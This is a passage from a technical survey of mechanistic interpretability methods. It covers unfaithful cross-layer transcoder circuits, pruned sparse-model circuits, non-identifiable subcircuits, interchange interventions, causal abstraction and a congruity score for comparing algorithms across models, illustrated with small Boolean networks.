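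### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this on a task where the researchers had set the original's weights by hand and therefore knew its mechanism. The inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 (true) or −1 (false). The task is to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes

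e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e, g and i are all 1. If c and d are equal, then g and h are both 0, so i is 0.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 inputs, and both predicted the outputs of both layers perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the original does. It could have read a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream, so requiring a match at each layer was not enough to force this result. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer version had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features predicted i directly from the inputs, and four of them worked like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination that makes the answer true.

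A simplified version of this table is

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

This formula gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, but holding e, f, g and h at zero before the second layer distinguishes it from the original. The original's i becomes zero for every input, while the formula's output doesn't change because it never uses those values. The two can also differ on inputs outside the training set. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives i = 1 and the formula gives 0.

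The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues charge an amount proportional to

tanh(c × length of all its decoder vectors joined together × activation)

where c is a constant. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, also uses the joint length. Suppose c times the activation is 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. A feature that writes to one layer costs tanh(1), or 0.76. If it writes to a second layer as well, the joint length is √2 and the cost rises only to 0.89. A separate feature in the second layer would bring the total to 1.52. Writing to more layers is therefore much cheaper than computing an intermediate result and using it in a second feature.

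One proposed remedy is to add the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. In the example, this raises the penalty for writing to two layers from 0.89 to 0.96, still far below 1.52, because tanh levels off. That may explain why someone who tried this remedy on Qwen 3 language models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Applying tanh to each length separately would raise the penalty in the example to 1.52.

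Another remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a feature could still skip steps within those five. The researchers also suggested rewarding features that track the original model's neurons, or penalising an uneven spread of features across layers, though the penalty might force a transcoder to create features where a layer does little. They had not systematically tested any of these remedies.

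### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the researchers looked for signs of the same shortcut and found what they call preliminary evidence. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but they came fairly evenly from all layers in per-layer graphs.

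*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. The method keeps exactly 360 active features per token and lets training distribute them over 36 layers. Layer 3 received an average of 13.8 active features per token, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, while the last layer received only 0.9. Layer 16, in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct, received the most, at 14.4. Early features thus seem to account for some of the later layers' output, though the distribution also reflects how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

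The method also increased the *replacement score* to 0.617, from 0.589 with the usual training method. This score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features and not through error corrections. It measures how much of the output the features account for, not whether the original model computes the output the same way. The Boolean transcoder would score a perfect 1 even though it skips a step, because it reconstructs everything and so has no error corrections.

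The two kinds of transcoder can also give quite different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B completes a memorised phrase in the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention on an invented licence had a similar effect.

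The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The interventions are good evidence that the verb features can affect the original model's output in many contexts. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account might be correct for this phrase.

### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

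Another approach makes the original model easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then searched for a small circuit that could perform a narrow task with all other units fixed at their average values. The search favors circuits with low task error and few units. Unlike transcoder training, it doesn't require the circuit's intermediate activations to match the original model's.

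A researcher who reimplemented the method also found small, readable circuits, but several differed internally from the original model. An attention head that helps choose "he" or "she" attended strongly to the person's name in the original but spread its attention evenly in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only units that responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Another unit was active on male names in the original but on female names in the circuit.

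Pruning could even produce circuits for a nonsensical task. When the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a circuit of about 30 units reached over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with pronouns as targets, needed about 10 units. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, finding one is weak evidence that the original model performs the task.

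A further task used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned using only sentences whose two names had different genders. In these, a circuit can find the correct pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low error on the training sentences, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, apparently because they used the second rule.

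The reimplementation set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, as Gao did. This usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The transformer's final normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, may also contribute to the problem. After pruning, it amplifies the few remaining contributions, so a circuit can succeed with only a small part of what the original model used. Fixing the scaling at the original model's values made the circuits much larger. On the task with two names, this change improved the circuits' answers on the new sentences in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

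## Many subcircuits for one small network

The pruning runs found different circuits for the same task, but a transformer has too many units for researchers to list all its circuits. In a small enough network, they can list every circuit and count how many reproduce the network's answers.

### Listing every subcircuit

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of forum posts, does this for networks trained on logic gates. One of the gates is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The network has two hidden layers of two units each and a single output, giving it 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 connections and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which of them to keep. With three units per layer, there would be 18 connections and 262,144 choices, which a computer can still check.

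Several different sets of units gave the right answer on all four inputs when the experimenters ran them in isolation. Many of these sets did not contain one another, so they were not one small circuit with different extra units added. Each set also worked with more than one choice of connections. Some of the circuits have the same number of connections but different wiring, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out either.

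In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, circuits are *non-identifiable* when several of them meet every criterion for explaining a network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) credits Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating this, and trains small networks on Boolean tasks to investigate when it happens. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. If this also holds for larger models, sparse weights may make a circuit easier to read without making it the only one that explains the network.

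### Noise, output values and distant inputs

The series began with an attempt to separate the candidates by their outputs. The network's answer is 1 if its output value is positive, so both the answers and the values could be compared.

Two candidate subcircuits, 34 and 44, did equally well on the four exact inputs. When the experimenters added noise to the inputs, subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's output value more closely around (0, 0), but subcircuit 34 gave the same answer as the network more often. Distant inputs such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1, did not distinguish between them.

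This network was trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the candidates differed more but not consistently, since one was more robust to noise and another did better on distant inputs. Some subcircuits beat the full network on certain noisy inputs. Training on little more than four points hardly constrains what a network does elsewhere, so agreement far from those points may depend on accidents of training unrelated to how the network computes the gate.

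### Changing units inside and outside the candidate

Every unit of a subcircuit is also a unit of the full network, so an experimenter can make the same change in both and compare the effects. *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post in the series, reports that subcircuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44 when the experimenters set shared units to values within their normal range. Most subcircuits passed when the values were extreme, so those tests were less informative. The units apply the tanh function, which levels off near 1 and −1, so very different changes probably had almost the same effect.

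The experimenters also changed units that a candidate leaves out, which shouldn't matter if the candidate fully explains the gate. Setting these units to normal values had little effect, but setting them to extreme values altered the network's behaviour enough that every candidate failed. Ordinary inputs may never produce such extreme values, which weakens this evidence against the candidates.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats all of a candidate's units as one component. The experimenters ran the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one. They put the candidate's clean values into the corrupted run to test whether those values are sufficient to restore the clean output. They also put its corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the clean values are necessary for that output. Several candidates had perfect scores on both tests.

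They then did the same with all the units outside the candidate. If those units can restore the clean output without the candidate, the candidate is incomplete. If corrupting them destroys the output, the candidate depends on them. Subcircuit 34 scored highest on both tests. But all the versions of it with the same units and different connections still tied, probably because the tests copy the values of units, not the connections between them.

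### The interchange intervention

None of these tests says what a unit computes. An interchange intervention can test that, provided that someone first proposes an algorithm.

Suppose a network takes three bits and should output 1 if a and b differ and c is 1. The proposed algorithm has two steps. It first computes s, the exclusive-or of a and b, and then outputs 1 if both s and c are 1. The test goes as follows:

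1. Run the network on a base input, such as a = 1, b = 1, c = 1. Here s is 0, so the output is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. Here s is 1, but the output is again 0 because c is 0.
3. Run it on the base input again, replacing the internal value that is supposed to hold s with its value from the source run.
4. Work out what the algorithm would do with s from the source and everything else from the base. With s = 1 and c = 1 it outputs 1. Compare this with the network's output.

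Neither ordinary run outputs 1, so the network's output can't match the prediction if the change has no effect or if the output is simply the same as the source's. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the network's output equals the prediction. The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of base and source.

One network that performs the task computes

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), y = ReLU(u + v + c − 1)

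Another computes

p = ReLU(a + c − 1), q = ReLU(b + c − 1), y = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)

The two computations give the same output for all eight inputs. The first computes the exclusive-or of two bits and then combines the result with c, while the second combines each bit with c and then computes the exclusive-or of the results.

| Values copied from the source run | Pairs that match the prediction, out of 64 |
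|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| u | 50 |
| u and v | 64 |
| p | 40 |
| p and q | 48 |

A quantity with no effect at all scores 48 out of 64, or 75%, as in the first row, because the algorithm's prediction differs from the base run's ordinary output on only 16 pairs. A score of 75% is therefore not evidence of partial success. Copying u alone scores only slightly higher.

In the second network, copying the whole hidden layer also matches only 48 pairs. When c is 0 in the source input, p and q are both 0 whatever a and b are, so the layer contains no s to copy. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same outputs on all eight inputs.

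### Causal abstraction and the search for a subspace

The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact in complicated ways. People describe such systems with fewer, larger variables. Geiger and colleagues want a strict criterion for when such a description is right, so that researchers don't settle for "just-so" stories about a network.

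The criterion requires a map from the network's internal states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. In the first network, the map sends u and v to s = u + v. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they usually check only interchange interventions, which copy in values produced by actual inputs.

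Neither u nor v alone holds s, and in a larger network a variable may be spread over hundreds of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed *distributed alignment search* for such cases. The method rotates the hidden layer into new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from the source run, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions on many pairs.

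In the first network, suitable coordinates are the sum u + v and the difference u − v (apart from scale). In the example above, u and v are both 0 in the base run, and u = 0 and v = 1 in the source run. Replacing the base run's sum with the source run's sum of 1, while keeping the difference at 0, gives u = v = 0.5. The output is then ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 − 1) = 1, as predicted. Copying only the sum matches all 64 pairs, because the rest of the network uses only the sum of these two units.

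The method tests both whether the copied value carries s and whether the network's remaining layers combine it with c as the algorithm does. Similarity scores that refit the readout test only whether the value carries s. For example, if we added a unit that holds s but has an outgoing weight of zero, a regression would recover s from that unit perfectly, but copying the unit would match only 48 pairs, the same as copying nothing.

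### Directions that act through a dormant unit

A subspace can also pass the test without taking part in the network's ordinary computation. Suppose a network has three hidden units and computes

h₁ = s, h₂ = 0, h₃ = s, y = ReLU(h₃ + 2h₂ + c − 1)

Only h₃ carries s to the output. The later layer does not use h₁. h₂ would affect that layer if it were nonzero, but it is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input.

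Copying the value along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally matches all 64 pairs, although deleting both units would leave every ordinary output unchanged. If s is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, this copying changes h₁ and h₂ from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The term 2h₂ then adds 1 to what the output unit receives, just as if s had changed to 1. If the values of s are reversed, it subtracts 1. Copying the two units whole matches only 48 pairs, because h₂ then has its usual value of 0.

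Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) wrote a reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and that the illusions his group had seen in practice came from the way it trained and evaluated its subspaces. (Geiger is an author of both papers.)

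The example with u and v partly supports the reply. The direction there is correct, but copying it also sets the units to values that no input produces, such as 0.5 and 0.5, so unusual internal values don't prove that a subspace is an illusion. The two examples differ in the role the units play on ordinary inputs. Deleting u and v makes every answer 0, while deleting h₁ and h₂ changes nothing. A perfect interchange score is therefore not enough to locate a variable, and the experimenter also needs to check that the pathway is active when nobody intervenes.

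### How to switch off the rest of the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. They can set the other units to zero, to their average values, or to their values on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a post about work by Miller and colleagues (2024), identifies six ways in which such experiments often vary and examines the effect on three published circuits.

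Suppose a model answers correctly when the sum of two units exceeds 1. The circuit includes the first unit, whose value is 0.6, and omits the second, which averages 0.5 on inputs from the task and 0.1 on ordinary web text. If we set the second unit to its task average, the sum is 1.1 and the circuit succeeds. If we set it to zero or to its web-text average, the sum is 0.6 or 0.7 and the circuit fails. The same circuit in the same model can therefore score 0% or 100%, depending on the value we give the omitted unit.

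The scores are still meaningful, since each choice tests something different. One task is *indirect object identification*, where a model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". According to the discussion of the post, replacing the activations outside the circuit with their averages over such sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. If those activations are set to zero instead, the circuit also has to work out that a name comes next. Anyone who reports a score therefore has to say whether they used zeros or averages and, for averages, which texts they averaged over.

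In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's measured effect varies a great deal from one input to another, even when they calculated it exactly. In the first network above, deleting v changes nothing on (1, 0, 1) but reverses the answer on (0, 1, 1). Methods for finding circuits combine many such measurements, and Méloux and colleagues report that these methods amplify the variation. Fast approximations add further noise. The researchers propose treating circuit discovery as statistical estimation, which implies that a single circuit found from one sample needs some measure of its uncertainty.

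### Several algorithms for one network

Interchange interventions can also fail to single out an algorithm. Copying u and v together supports the claim that the first network computes s. But another algorithm first computes the difference a − b, which is 1, 0 or −1, and only later takes its absolute value and combines it with c. If u and v together represent that difference, copying them matches this algorithm's predictions on all 64 pairs too. Under this second algorithm, unlike the first, the exclusive-or is not yet finished at this layer.

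A narrower intervention can help here. The sum u + v passes on its own, and it can't hold the difference because it doesn't distinguish 1 from −1. But no narrower intervention could tell whether the variable means "a and b differ" or "a and b are equal", since an algorithm could use either and reverse it in the next step. That ambiguity is harmless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues as showing that researchers can align many algorithms with the same network, so the problem goes beyond changes of name.

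### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues therefore allow any invertible map. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such maps can align any network with any algorithm for the task.

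This can happen with a lookup table. Suppose a single hidden unit holds a different code from 0 to 7 for each of the eight inputs, and the rest of the network looks up the answer to each code. A linear map can only rescale the code, so an experimenter can copy all of it or nothing, and either choice matches 48 pairs. A non-linear map can relabel each code with three bits, called s, b and c. The base input (1, 1, 1) has the label 0, 1, 1. Changing s to 1 gives the label 1, 1, 1, which belongs to the input (0, 1, 1). The network looks up the code for that input and correctly outputs 1.

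The table passes on all 64 pairs this way, although no quantity in it represents s. The map computes the exclusive-or, and the network only has to give the right answer for whichever input the map selects. With a map this powerful, the intervention test only tests outputs, and the likelihood ratio between the proposed algorithm and a lookup table is one.

The proof assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer can be set to values that produce any given output, and that no layer loses information about the input. The last assumption fails for the network with p and q, where all four inputs with c = 0 give the same hidden values. Sutter and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for language models, and prove that it almost surely holds for transformers with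 random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.

They also trained such maps. One task was to decide whether the tests x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same result. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that computes these equalities fell substantially in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find earlier. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

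The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B and so determines which name comes next. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size before the models had been trained, when none of them could do the task. A map can achieve this if the hidden layer still distinguishes the inputs and, for each name, some setting of the layer's values makes the model output that name. The map can then learn which setting to use.

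The trained maps have limits. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies x₁ and does everything else in one step scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it. On the name task, the score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The maps had generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so holding back some sentences at random would not have exposed the problem.

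Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason, but say they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too can supply part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

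### Fixing the terms in advance

All these difficulties are worse when the experimenter can choose the map, the inputs or the algorithm after seeing the results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes some choices harder to adjust by fixing the second input for each intervention in advance and scoring submissions on a private test set. An experimenter can also apply the same search to a network with random weights. If the search scores as high there, the score reflects the power of the map.

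Choosing informative pairs also helps. In the three-bit task, the predicted output differs from the outputs of both ordinary runs in only four of the 64 pairs. These combine a base input of (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1) with a source input of (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). A quantity with no effect fails on all four, and so does copying the source's entire hidden state. Success on these four pairs is better evidence against both alternatives than a high average over all 64.

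Suppose a researcher has specified the variable, allowed only rotations of one layer, and chosen the inputs before the search. If the intervention passes on new inputs, fails in a random network, and acts through a pathway that is active on ordinary inputs, this is good evidence that the layer carries the variable and that later layers use it as the algorithm does. The evidence applies to inputs like those tested and to the algorithm's level of detail. For the network with u and v, it would support "compute the exclusive-or, then combine it with c", but it would not show how the network computes the exclusive-or from a and b. The researcher would have to propose and test a more detailed algorithm for that step.

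## Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

An interchange intervention can test whether a network follows an algorithm only after someone has written the algorithm down, and nobody can write down the algorithms behind most of what language models do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether two models use the same algorithm without describing it. If the method works, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

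Pairing up the parts of two models isn't enough to show whether they use the same algorithm. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the position of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so the first head in layer 3 may do different jobs in two models, even if they have the same design and training data. A circuit can also fit more than one algorithm, and different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva therefore compare sets of models, counting two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

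### Variants and a score

Nobody can list every model that implements an unknown algorithm, but one can sample some. If an attention head has no effect on a model's answers, changing its output should leave the algorithm intact. Each such change produces a variant of the model. One round of the procedure goes as follows:

1. Make two variants of model 1 and two of model 2 by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour.
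2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between the two variants of model 1, and between one of them and a variant of model 2. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, in whichever direction the error is larger.
4. Give model 1 a point if its two variants are at least as close to each other as to model 2's.
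5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the models' roles reversed.

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rounds in which each model gets its point, the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

When both sets of variants come from the same distribution, a model's own variant is closer half the time, so both shares are 1/2 and the score is 1. When a model's own variant is always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. The tallies below are invented and cover ten rounds each.

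| Invented case | Points for model 1 | Points for model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants hard to tell apart | 6 | 5 | 1 − \|1.1 − 1\| = 0.9 |
| Variants clearly separate | 10 | 9 | 1 − \|1.9 − 1\| = 0.1 |
| Lopsided | 10 | 0 | 1 − \|1.0 − 1\| = 1 |

The formula has a weakness in the lopsided case. Suppose model 1's variants all lie close to one point, and model 2's lie around that point at a distance of 5, in many different directions. Two of model 2's variants are typically about 7 apart, so each is closer to model 1's variants than to the other. The score is a perfect 1 even though the two sets don't overlap. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal this.

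### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on a simple task, using algorithms they had written. A model takes ten numbers from 1 to 10 and outputs whether each number appears exactly once. Four of the six algorithms start by sorting the list. One of the four then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which works because two copies of a number would end up side by side. The other two algorithms look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count repeats. With three numbers, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no repeat, while (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1).

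They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and compiled it into a transformer. For each algorithm, they trained 100 new transformers to respond to interventions the same way the compiled one did. The new transformers had 2 to 6 layers and internal vectors with 32 to 2,048 entries. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. That would be easy to reach if the test lists were random, because only about 0.04% of random lists are permutations, and a model that always answered "no" would be right about the rest.

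Models with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva suggest that intermediate scores could indicate broad similarities, such as a shared sorting step. The 0.43 appears to include the comparisons of each of the four sorting algorithms with itself. If those four scores were about 1, the average between different sorting algorithms was only about 0.24.

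The high scores for identical algorithms are weak evidence. Both sets of variants came from the same collection of 100 models, so symmetry would push the score towards 1 whatever the distance measured. A better test would build two collections for the same algorithm in different ways. The low scores are more informative, because they show that linear distances can separate algorithms when accuracy can't. Differences in size may have made the algorithms slightly easier to separate, since every new transformer had at least as many layers and heads as the compiled one it imitated.

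Sun and Toneva trained these variants from algorithms they already knew. If the algorithm were unknown, they would have to make the variants by altering irrelevant parts of an existing model. The experiment also left out this step, which matters most in practice.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

They did alter existing models in their next experiment, which used the indirect object identification task discussed earlier. In this task, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. Its last step relies on *name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name and copy it.

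In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the values outside it with values from a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. The algorithm was similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. It also stayed much the same during training, even as individual heads took on or lost roles.

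*Copy suppression heads* have different effects in the GPT-2 and Pythia circuits. These heads make a word less likely if it has already appeared in the text and the model is already strongly predicting it. In GPT-2 they suppress the correct name, which hurts performance. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia is already strongly predicting both names when these heads act. The heads suppress "John", which occurs more often, and so help the model answer "Mary".

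Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by leaving the heads in the known circuit alone and replacing the outputs of other heads with their outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared hidden activations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The exceptions were Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, which scored unusually high. Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation but suggest that the name-mover heads may be similar.

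This grouping agrees with the earlier circuit studies across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 30. But the two families also differ in architecture and training text, and either difference could lower the scores between them. A stronger test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

The high scores within families are also puzzling. A variant has the same weights as its original and differs only in the outputs of heads that supposedly don't matter, so it should be much closer to the original than a model of another size is. Perhaps altering those heads changes the hidden layers a lot. Lopsided tallies could also produce high scores, and the averages alone don't rule that out.

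Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks. In one, it identified parts of speech from examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". In the other, it predicted the next token of ordinary text. The score over all next tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which is consistent with these depending mainly on grammar. For articles and prepositions it was no different from the overall score. Each experiment needs its own baseline, because 0.48 is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, even though predicting arbitrary text surely takes more than identifying parts of speech.

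### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva claim to prove that representational similarity is both necessary and sufficient for two models to share an algorithm. They define the distance D between two algorithms by finding, for each implementation of one, the nearest implementation of the other, and taking the largest of these distances in either direction. The width κ of an algorithm is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. If d is the linear distance between the two models' hidden activations, their main bounds are

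D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) ÷ (L + 1)

The other symbols come from the assumptions:

- The two models' outputs differ by less than Δ on the task.
- In model i, a linear map can predict the output from any layer, and any layer from the output, with an error below δᵢ.
- Changing a circuit changes its hidden representations by at most L times as much.
- The distance between implementations depends only on quantities that one can recover from the hidden representations with an error below ω.

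The upper bound also requires at least one implementation of the second algorithm that fits the first model's architecture and has layers satisfying the second condition.

That second condition is very demanding. The copying network from the discussion of linear networks fails it, because x₁ and x₂ can't be recovered from their sum. A small δ rules out layers that contain much information beyond the output. It therefore also removes much of the freedom to alter hidden layers, which is what made similarity scores unreliable. A large δ allows such layers but loosens both bounds.

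A more basic problem is that the lower bound is never above zero, so it adds nothing to the fact that a distance can't be negative. This follows from a lemma in the paper's appendix, which shows that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under the same assumptions. The upper bound is still meaningful, but measuring d barely changes it. If both widths are 2 and each of ω, δ₁, δ₂ and Δ is 0.1, then d lies between 0 and 0.3, and the upper bound lies between 4.5 and 4.8.

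A third theorem, about the score itself, gives a lower bound on the probability p that a model's own variant is closer, but the bound includes a freely chosen margin. A large enough margin would make p equal to 1 for any two models, even if their sets of variants are identical and p must therefore be 1/2 by symmetry. The proof needs a further condition, that the distance between the algorithms exceeds the width of the first by twice the margin. With that condition, the theorem explains why well-separated algorithms should get low scores. It doesn't show that a high score means a shared algorithm, so the case for the method rests mostly on the experiments.

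### Which parts may change

Comparing sets of variants does address the problem of freely altered hidden layers, because the variants show how far apart two versions of the same model can be. Linear maps deal with another part of the problem. An unrestricted linear map turns the copying network's hidden layer into the adding network's exactly, so the distance between them is zero. (Sun and Toneva's formal definition is stricter, because it forbids maps that lengthen any vector, and this map lengthens some by 62%.)

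Neither remedy works for some alterations. Both hidden units of the copying network affect its output, so there is no irrelevant unit to alter, and no linear map can recover its hidden layer from the minimal network's. Linear maps also miss close relations that are non-linear, such as the one between sin x and sin² x, an example from *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024). But allowing arbitrary non-linear maps would be too permissive, as it was for causal abstraction.

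The readout remains untested too, because networks with identical hidden layers can still use them differently.

The researcher must also fix the level of detail at which to describe the models. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two models with the same outputs would count as equivalent, because a researcher could describe each as a single step from input to output. A researcher could also build a third model that runs both side by side and averages their answers, and each original would then be a valid description of it. In their procedure, the choice of which parts to alter sets the level of detail.

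Making that choice requires knowing beforehand which parts are irrelevant. Sun and Toneva argue that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because it only requires finding individual parts whose removal has no effect. But parts that have no effect when removed individually can matter together. If two heads both copy the correct name and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the test would label both irrelevant, even though altering both would break the behaviour. For the sentences about John and Mary, Sun and Toneva could rely on published circuits, but on a new task they would have to identify the irrelevant parts themselves.

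### Other comparisons between models

Moving information from one model into another tests the readout as well as the hidden layer. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) learns a rotation for each model that picks out the part of its hidden layer affecting a chosen behaviour. The experimenters copy that part from one model into the other and check whether the second model's behaviour changes as expected. They need to know what behaviour to expect, but they don't have to specify a full algorithm.

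*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to compare circuits in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on indirect object identification. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, copied from another sentence, would reliably make the model give that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two each. With a success threshold of 95%, even the five models that differed only in their seed needed different numbers of heads, either two or three.

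These results show that equally accurate models can have different circuits. They are weaker evidence of different algorithms, because Tigges et al. found that circuit size can fluctuate during training while the algorithm stays the same. He et al. also saw this in a model whose circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. The comparison also depends on how the circuits are tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that tests overstate a circuit's accuracy unless they keep only the connections that the circuit includes.

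He and colleagues also calculate how many interventions it takes to establish such a claim. Let D* be the average information per intervention that distinguishes the model from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. To keep the probability of a false claim below α, an experimenter needs on average at least

ln(1/α) ÷ D*

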